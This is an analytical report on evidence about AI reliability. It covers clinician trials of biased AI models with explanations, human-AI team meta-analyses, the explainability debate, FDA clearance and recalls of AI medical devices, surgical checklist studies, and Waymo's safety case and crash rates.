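Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published the best-known trial of this kind in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

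Each clinician read nine vignettes (written patient cases) about people in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI and served as a baseline. Six came with AI predictions, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray, and those for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

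Clinicians made 73% of the diagnoses correctly without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| AI model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. One likely reason they didn't is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why. A clinician has to work out that the bright area is bone, that bone density reflects age, and that age alone is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia.

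Taken at face value, the figures imply that clinicians without heat maps would do worse with this AI than without it if its advice were biased in more than about 20% of their cases. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. The gap between these thresholds is as uncertain as the differences in the table.

The researchers assigned explanations at random, so the trial is good evidence of how explanations affect people reading cases online. But the participants could not examine a patient or order another test, and their mistakes would harm no one. They also had only six cases to discover that a model was biased, while a hospital doctor might notice over several months that it diagnoses every elderly patient with pneumonia. The trial also does not show how often hospitals encounter such models, because the researchers decided how much of the advice was biased.

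### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians can't spot wrong predictions, software could withhold them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. Half of the AI-assisted cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw these predictions, and the other instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". The table gives the results for these predictions.

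| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The 12-point drop in accuracy from wrong predictions is statistically significant, although the 95% interval for each accuracy figure spans almost 30 points. Withholding those predictions prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Hospital software wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would choose less accurately.

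### Practice at finding an AI's mistakes

Training might work better than heat maps alone. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested training with 234 members of the public, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews.

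Between two rounds of ten reviews, 177 participants practised debugging on eight more. They corrected misleading highlights, judged whether the AI was right, and then received feedback from the software on what they had missed. The other 57 participants assessed the same eight reviews without feedback.

| Participants who practised debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
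| Correct advice accepted, when their own first answer was wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when their own first answer was right | 64% | 61% |

After the practice, people relied on the AI less and were no better at choosing when to rely on it. Of the three declines, He and colleagues report only the fall in accuracy as clearly significant. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 80%.

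The practice material may explain part of this. The AI was wrong in half of the debugging exercises but only a fifth of the real tasks, so the practice gave people too low an opinion of it. Fatigue is another possible cause, because the sessions averaged 51 minutes instead of the planned 30, and changes in reliance did not differ significantly across the experimental groups. The experiment is a reason for caution, but it tested only one short exercise on paid online workers. A hospital could train its staff on a representative sample of an AI's successes and failures.

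### Persuasive explanations and useful ones

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) more clearly separates whether AI persuades people from whether they catch its errors. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. The researchers randomly assigned what accompanied the AI's answer. The table shows how much the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

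| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they mainly made people trust the AI more. In one case the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation supported the mistake by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Written explanations helped overall because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would do more harm than good, compared with showing only the AI's answer, once its accuracy fell below about 58%.

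Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease themselves. Written explanations did not mislead the doctors as they had the public, and the doctors benefited even when the AI was wrong. But they benefited most when the AI gave only its answer and a confidence figure. Xu, quoted in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, concluded that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Expertise is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two groups also did different tasks. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change.

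Among specialists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found the largest benefit. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when they worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains were smaller and not statistically significant when the model gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation (5.0 points) or listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications (2.5 points).

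Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their claim that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The reasoning seems to have made them more willing to accept correct advice. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so radiologists who saw its reasoning received better advice. The explanations had no significant effect in a check limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, but this check excluded many of the cases where the model's help mattered most.

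The five-item list did worse at preventing over-reliance. When a wrong diagnosis appeared at the top with a wrong explanation, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. A list of five options can look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

Explanations may help clinicians more if they use the signs clinicians already check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how 76 dermatologists performed when given AI advice with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without, a statistically significant gain, but 20 did worse with explanations and 34 did better.

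In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before forming their own. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* notes that requiring an independent judgment first can reduce over-reliance. A hospital can require this without using any explanation method, although it takes staff time.

### Results across many studies

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Combining them improved performance when the person was better at the task alone, but reduced it when the AI was.

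In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI clearly outperformed people without it (g = 0.53), but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. The explanations may have helped people catch errors, but the result is equally consistent with explanations persuading people to trust the AI more, which usually raises scores when the AI is stronger than the person. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

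In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 2024 collection to see whether explanations work when participants learn the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

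This is a promising lead because feedback would let people learn which explanations accompany mistakes, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also involved feedback, and no experiment in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Hospitals would also find it hard to provide feedback, since a doctor may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never.

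### Accuracy first or explanations first

Philosophers disagree about whether unexplainable AI systems should be used for high-stakes decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, presents the case for prioritizing accuracy, then argues against it. London, who defends prioritizing accuracy, points out that medicine has often relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable process justifies trust in its results, provided experts also consider its inputs relevant to the decision. Krishnan adds that developers can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes, without explaining the model. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital cost score in much the same way.

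Buijsman replies that a model's accuracy affects patients only through how people use the model. In one experiment he cites, people judged hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was 86% accurate. They got 53.9% right, while people without AI got 55.5% right, because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters chose worse candidates with an 85% accurate AI than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

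The experiments support Buijsman's claim that accurate advice doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they give much weaker support to his claim that explanations would fix this. He accepts that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement, and suggests that they failed because users still didn't understand the AI. That may be right, but the same reason could be given for any explanation that fails. Researchers could test it by checking whether users can predict the AI's next answer, and whether the users who predict it correctly catch more of its errors. Buijsman also cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance.

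The pooled results also give the accuracy-first side an argument. If the AI outperforms people and they tend to make its results worse, patients might do better if it decided alone. But then nobody would be there to stop a model like the one that rated asthma patients as low-risk, a fault that accuracy tests did not reveal.

Buijsman's other argument is about contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. If a hospital refuses a patient a place in a care programme and gives only a risk score as the reason, the patient can't tell what to dispute. If the hospital adds that the score is low because its records show no recent admissions, the patient can reply that the admissions were to another hospital. That could correct the decision and expose a gap in the data that affects other patients.

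Knowing which data the hospital used would be enough in this example. Buijsman argues that an explanation becomes necessary when the facts are right and the patient objects to how the system weighed them. Developers also need to know why a system made a mistake so they can prevent it from happening again, though they can sometimes infer the reason from a pattern of errors. None of the trials with clinicians tested this argument, because they stopped at the first decision. A suitable trial would give reasons to only some of the people refused and count how many wrong decisions each group got overturned.

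Buijsman doesn't want to ban opaque AI. He accepts that the argument from outcomes doesn't count against a system that still leads to better results after people have misused and misunderstood it. He proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI's reasoning, and that organisations should avoid systems whose output is nearly the decision itself. An AI that pointed a doctor to an overlooked test result would fit this rule, but one that gave a 90% chance of pneumonia for the doctor to approve would not.

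## Clinical testing and recalls of AI medical devices

Doctors who can't tell when an AI is wrong depend on it having been tested before they use it. Testing before sale and monitoring for faults afterwards are both part of risk management. Medical devices are one of the few areas where researchers can compare the amount of testing with a public record of failures, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, summaries of the evidence for them and a database of recalls.

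### What a company must show before it sells a device

Nearly all of these devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, this means the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. The stricter route, premarket approval, instead requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate.

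A 510(k) application doesn't have to include tests on patients. The FDA accepts performance data from bench, animal or clinical testing, depending on the device. Its draft guidance, *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions*, describes situations that call for clinical data, such as when other tests can't establish equivalence to the predicate device or when that device turns out to be riskier than people thought.

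Comparing a new device with an older one, called its predicate, is a sensible way to check a small change, but it works less well over several generations. Suppose the tests can't detect a drop of less than two percentage points in the share of tumours found. Each new device could then be slightly worse than its predicate, and after five generations the loss could approach ten points without any comparison failing. The comparison also provides little information if nobody tested the first device properly. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, point out that a device can serve as a predicate even if its maker has voluntarily recalled it.

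One study examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

### What counts as clinical validation

The FDA's documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. For 218 they stated that there had been none, and for 180 they didn't make it clear. The 505 studies varied widely in design:

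- 193 were retrospective, meaning that they used existing patient records.
- 41 were prospective, meaning that they followed new patients, but did not assign anyone at random.
- 12 were randomised trials.
- For the remaining 259, the documents did not state the design.

"Clinically validated" can therefore mean different things. A retrospective study can show that software reads stored scans correctly, but not that doctors make better decisions with it. It may not even show that the software works in new hospitals, where the COVID-19 detectors failed. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave results by sex and 117 by age, so for most devices a hospital can't use the public documents to check whether performance differs between these groups.

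Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, extended the count to December 2025 and linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar proxy.

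The count of 34 is probably too low, because the researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that those pages left out. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomised studies on a shorter list. Even so, trials of patient outcomes are clearly rare, so researchers studying whether testing makes devices more reliable have had to use recalls instead.

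### Why recalls are an imperfect measure of failure

In a recall, a company corrects a product or takes it off the market, usually voluntarily. It has to notice the fault first, so the number of recalls depends on how many faults there are and on how hard people look for them. Here are two invented companies:

| | Close monitoring | Little monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on sale | 100 | 100 |
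| Devices with a serious fault | 5 | 10 |
| Share of faults found | 80% | 30% |
| Recalls | 4 | 3 |

The first company's devices have half as many faults but more recalls. A researcher who counted only recalls would conclude that monitoring makes devices worse.

Recalls were much more common among AI medical devices with reported problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched for 903 devices in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems reported by manufacturers, health workers and others, and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither.

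Faulty devices should attract more reports, which would explain part of this link. But recalls were also common among devices whose reports identified no fault. Companies had recalled nine of the 18 devices with reports containing too little information to classify, and five of the 16 with reports in which nobody could identify a problem. These groups are small and overlap, but they suggest that attention is associated with recalls even when the reports don't describe a defect. It is also uncertain whether the reports came before the recalls, because the researchers recorded only whether a device had ever had a report. A European safety notice may simply be the company's announcement of the same correction as the recall.

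Recalls have other weaknesses as a measure of reliability. A company can recall a device for a fault unrelated to its AI, such as a bad battery, or fix a bad model through a software update that nobody labels a recall. A model that misses more illness in one group of patients may never be recalled if no hospital compares the groups. Unlike crashes per mile for driverless cars, recalls per device don't account for how much a device is used, so a scanner in one clinic counts the same as software in a thousand hospitals.

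### Recalls of devices without reported validation

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

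Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This early concentration seems real and not just the result of a surge of new products, which have only had time for early recalls. Using a method that allows for short follow-up, the researchers estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The pattern fits the idea that testing before sale misses faults that show up quickly in use, although companies may also watch new products more closely than old ones.

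Lee and colleagues classified each device by whether its reported validation was retrospective, prospective or absent. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) compared with validated devices. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 4% of validated devices had a recall, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 10% of devices without reported validation had one.

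Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective studies and 2.0 for those with prospective studies. This rough comparison showed no sign that prospective studies, which are more demanding, were associated with fewer recalls than retrospective ones, but there were too few recalled devices to rule this out.

The link with company type was even stronger. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch quickly. But public companies may also sell more units, make more equipment with moving parts and have larger complaint departments, and any of these could raise the number of recalls without making the AI worse.

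### The same list with more adjustments

Ren and colleagues' study is the more detailed of the two, but it doesn't independently confirm Lee and colleagues' findings, because both teams started from the same FDA list and most of the devices must be the same. Ren and colleagues, who used data that Windecker and colleagues had collected, had 43 recalled devices, while Lee and colleagues found 60 three months later. The later list had only 47 more devices, which are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the number of recalls evidently depends partly on how researchers match the records.

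The table shows the raw recall rates alongside the one-year risks from Ren and colleagues' statistical model. The modelled risks are for one kind of device, which the researchers describe as typical and which has no reports in either safety source.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled one-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
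| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Unclear | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw figures, companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. The raw odds ratio is 3.2, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. In the model, the risk without a study is only about 1.3 times as high, a difference of 1.2 percentage points, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. (The percentages themselves aren't comparable between the columns, because the raw rates cover each device's whole time on the market.)

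Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, because much of the uncertainty is about the general level of risk, which affects every row. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which devices are recalled over time, is a better guide. Devices whose documents left it unclear whether there had been a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had one, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. This interval is compatible with both a large effect and no effect. Ren and colleagues counted the result as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above one, a looser standard than most medical research uses.

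### How hardware confounds the comparison

In the model, recall was most strongly associated with hardware, not testing. Companies had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Hardware can overheat, break or arrive badly assembled, and a company can often fix standalone software with an update.

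If hardware devices are also less likely to have a clinical study, they will make untested devices look less reliable even if testing has no effect. Suppose that companies recall 2% of software products and 12% of hardware products, whether or not there was a study:

| | Software | Hardware | Expected recalls | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 devices with a study | 450 | 50 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 3% |
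| 200 devices without a study | 100 | 100 | 2 + 12 = 14 | 7% |

The gap in the invented example is almost as large as the real one, even though the studies in the example prevented no recalls. Hardware could explain all of the real gap only if it made up about 5% of the devices with a study and 57% of those without. An imbalance that extreme seems unlikely, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the clearance period and the medical specialty, but not for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high.

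The "typical" device in Ren and colleagues' model includes hardware, although only about a quarter of the devices do. Dividing its risks by the hazard ratio for hardware, 4.45, gives a rough one-year recall risk for software alone of about 0.8% with a study and 1.1% without.

The model may also underestimate the benefit of testing. It pulls weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices but can shrink a real effect. It also adjusts for reported problems by comparing devices with similar reports. If a company skips a clinical study and so misses a fault, the fault will first appear as a problem report and then lead to a recall. Adjusting for reports then leaves out some of the harm that the study might have prevented.

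Devices with a reported study probably have somewhat fewer recalls than similar devices without one, but the size of the difference and the reason for it are uncertain. The study may have found faults in time to fix them, or companies that pay for studies may be more careful in general.

Ren and colleagues also found that companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of usage problems, in which people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. This fits the trials with clinicians. A study that runs software on stored images has no users, so it can't find such problems.

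### Monitoring in 480 AI incidents

Regulators keep no recall list for most AI products outside medicine, so researchers use collections of news reports instead. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of failures and harms. They searched the reports with software for signs that organisations had followed the monitoring, reporting and response rules in the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and European data-protection law.

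Organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits brought the other 456 to light. The researchers rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's rule on monitoring after sale, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). They call internal monitoring the intervention most closely associated with accountable behaviour and recommend that organisations start with it.

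The scoring method can explain this gap, which is too large to be due to chance. The researchers judged compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident was detected, so an organisation that found its own fault scored well on monitoring almost by definition. The gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%, on their score for NIST's framework, which combines monitoring with four other provisions.

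The 24 cases are also an unusual sample, because incidents that companies find and quietly fix themselves usually never reach a public database. Those that do may come from unusually open organisations, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. No one checked the software's ratings against experts' judgement. The sample begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so for many of these incidents "non-compliant" can't mean that a company broke the law.

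The study's compliance scores do not measure error rates, a more important limitation for reliability. Because the database contains only systems that failed, even perfect scoring could not show whether monitored systems fail less often. The study is reasonable evidence that outsiders discover most of the AI failures that become public, but very weak evidence that monitoring prevents failures.

### Surgical checklists in use and on paper

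Surgeons have studied a similar question for longer and with better data. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating teams to confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after the introduction of a surgical safety checklist (3,733 before, 3,955 after). The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. At each hospital, a local investigator led the project, received information about the hospital's weak points and trained the staff. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time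 rose from 56% to 83%.

Ontario later made checklists mandatory. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, published in 2014, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is consistent with a modest reduction in deaths but not with a halving.

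One explanation is that many Ontario teams filled in the checklist without really using it. Lucian Leape of Harvard took this view in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared medical records with videos of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the videos. The researchers counted an item on video only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. But saying the items aloud is part of the procedure because it lets the rest of the team notice a mistake.

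The other explanation is that the first study overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the research. At one of the eight hospitals, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have helped there in ways the six steps don't measure, such as better communication, or something else may have changed. The benefit was also less certain at the hospitals in rich countries, which are the fairest comparison for Ontario. Deaths there fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

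*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial that gives some evidence that the checklist helps. Two Norwegian hospitals introduced it in five surgical specialties, one after another in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% before the change to 11.5% in operations where staff used all three parts of the checklist. Counting only those operations could overstate the benefit, since teams may skip steps in difficult cases. However, the reduction was only slightly smaller when every operation after the change was included, at 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. The overall fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, was not statistically significant.

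Large programmes can succeed too. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which the checklist was part of a national safety programme. Deaths after surgery fell by 37%, while other hospital patients saw no similar improvement, although the rest of the programme may explain part of the fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results elsewhere.

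The surgical checklist most likely helps when teams use it and have support to change how they work, and requiring it probably achieves much less on its own. Rules for AI could easily have the same weakness. An FDA record that a clinical study took place is similar to a tick in a surgical record, particularly for the 259 studies whose documents don't state the design.

### What a convincing study of AI devices would need

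The Norwegian design would suit AI well. For example, 20 hospitals that already use the same device could introduce a monitoring programme in random order, a few at a time. Each hospital in the programme would check the device's output against confirmed diagnoses every month and adjust or suspend the device when errors rise. Differences in hardware or manufacturer couldn't confound the result because every hospital would use the same device, and the staggered start would let researchers separate the programme's effect from general improvement.

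The researchers would also have to look equally hard for errors before and after each hospital starts the monitoring programme. Otherwise, the programme would appear to cause the extra errors it detects. Independent doctors could review the same number of randomly chosen cases each month, without knowing which hospitals had started. The researchers should observe what staff do when the monitoring reveals a problem, and keep every hospital in the main analysis, including those that neglect the programme. A similar trial could test premarket validation by having some hospitals run a device on their own recent cases before they switch it on.

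Recalls would be a poor outcome measure for such research even if companies found every fault, because there are too few devices. Researchers would need about 4,300 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one-year recall risks of 3.7% and 4.9%, and the FDA had authorised only 1,357 in total by December 2025. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of ill patients that a device misses would take about 900 ill patients before the change and 900 after it, or more if the hospitals differ widely.

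## Safety management and crash rates of robotaxis

It is hard to judge a medical device's reliability from recalls, partly because nobody counts how often each device is used. The reliability of robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, is easier to measure. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, and one of them, Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crashes per mile. Waymo has also described how it decides that its cars are ready for the road.

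### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts with a broad claim, such as "these cars can carry passengers on these streets without a driver", and divides it into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence a person can check. A claim that the car yields to pedestrians might be supported by thousands of simulated crossings. The safety case must then include an explanation of why those crossings resemble real ones, which critics can dispute.

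Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the car industry. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides the sources of harm into three kinds: architectural (a blind spot between sensors), behavioural (driving too close to a cyclist) and operational (a stranger getting into the car). The division helps because good driving alone does not make a robotaxi safe. When Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one most clearly the company's fault involved a detached wheel, not the driving software.

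People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may collect the evidence that favours it. Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge this and hope that publishing their method will reduce the concern, but they did not publish the safety case itself.

### From hazard analysis to release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version of its system. Roughly in order, the work goes like this:

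1. Engineers list hazards, including broken parts, hacking and foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely each one is and how bad it could plausibly get, and look for countermeasures where the risk exceeds a target.
2. They write requirements for the system and test each one. Any risk that stays above "very low" goes on a list with a deadline for resolving it.
3. In simulation, the software faces dangerous situations that other road users start. Waymo compares its collisions with those of a modelled human driver who is sober and watching the road.
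4. Analysts predict the crash rate per million miles from real collisions, near misses and simulations of how those events could have turned out, then compare it with a human rate.
5. Other reviews cover traffic rules, stopping in bad places, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists.
6. A steering committee recommends a decision, and a Safety Board makes it.

No formula combines the twelve results, so the final decision is a judgement. Waymo sets its own targets but leaves the numbers out of the paper, so outsiders can see what it measures but not what score a car needs. Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to decide when a system is ready.

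Approval comes with conditions on where the cars may drive, how quickly the new software spreads through the fleet and how many miles the fleet may cover in each city. A mileage cap limits the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet, because the expected number of dangerous events is:

events per mile × miles driven

If a fault causes a dangerous event once every 10 million miles on average, a fleet limited to 1 million miles has about a 10% chance of encountering it, while one that drives 30 million miles has a 95% chance. Capping mileage limits the damage from a fault but also delays its discovery, so some faults will appear only once the service is large.

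*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release to check whether the cars' performance in use matches the results on which their approval was based. If it doesn't, Waymo can suspend part or all of the service, and can also issue a recall through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A recall for a software fault can be carried out by updating the software, without taking the car to a garage.

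### How Waymo measured its crash rate

Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 at the human rate. The count includes every such crash in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

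The human crash rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes so that it can be compared with Waymo's rate, which does the same. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

Waymo also raised the human rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Reassuringly, the reduction in airbag-deployment crashes was 82% with no such correction.

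The adjustment for place matters more in some cities than others, because robotaxis tend to work in busy districts where people crash more often. The adjusted benchmark is:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here w is the share of Waymo's miles driven in an area and r is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average across the city is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, the fair human rate to compare them with is 4.8.

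The table shows injury crashes per million miles in each city.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

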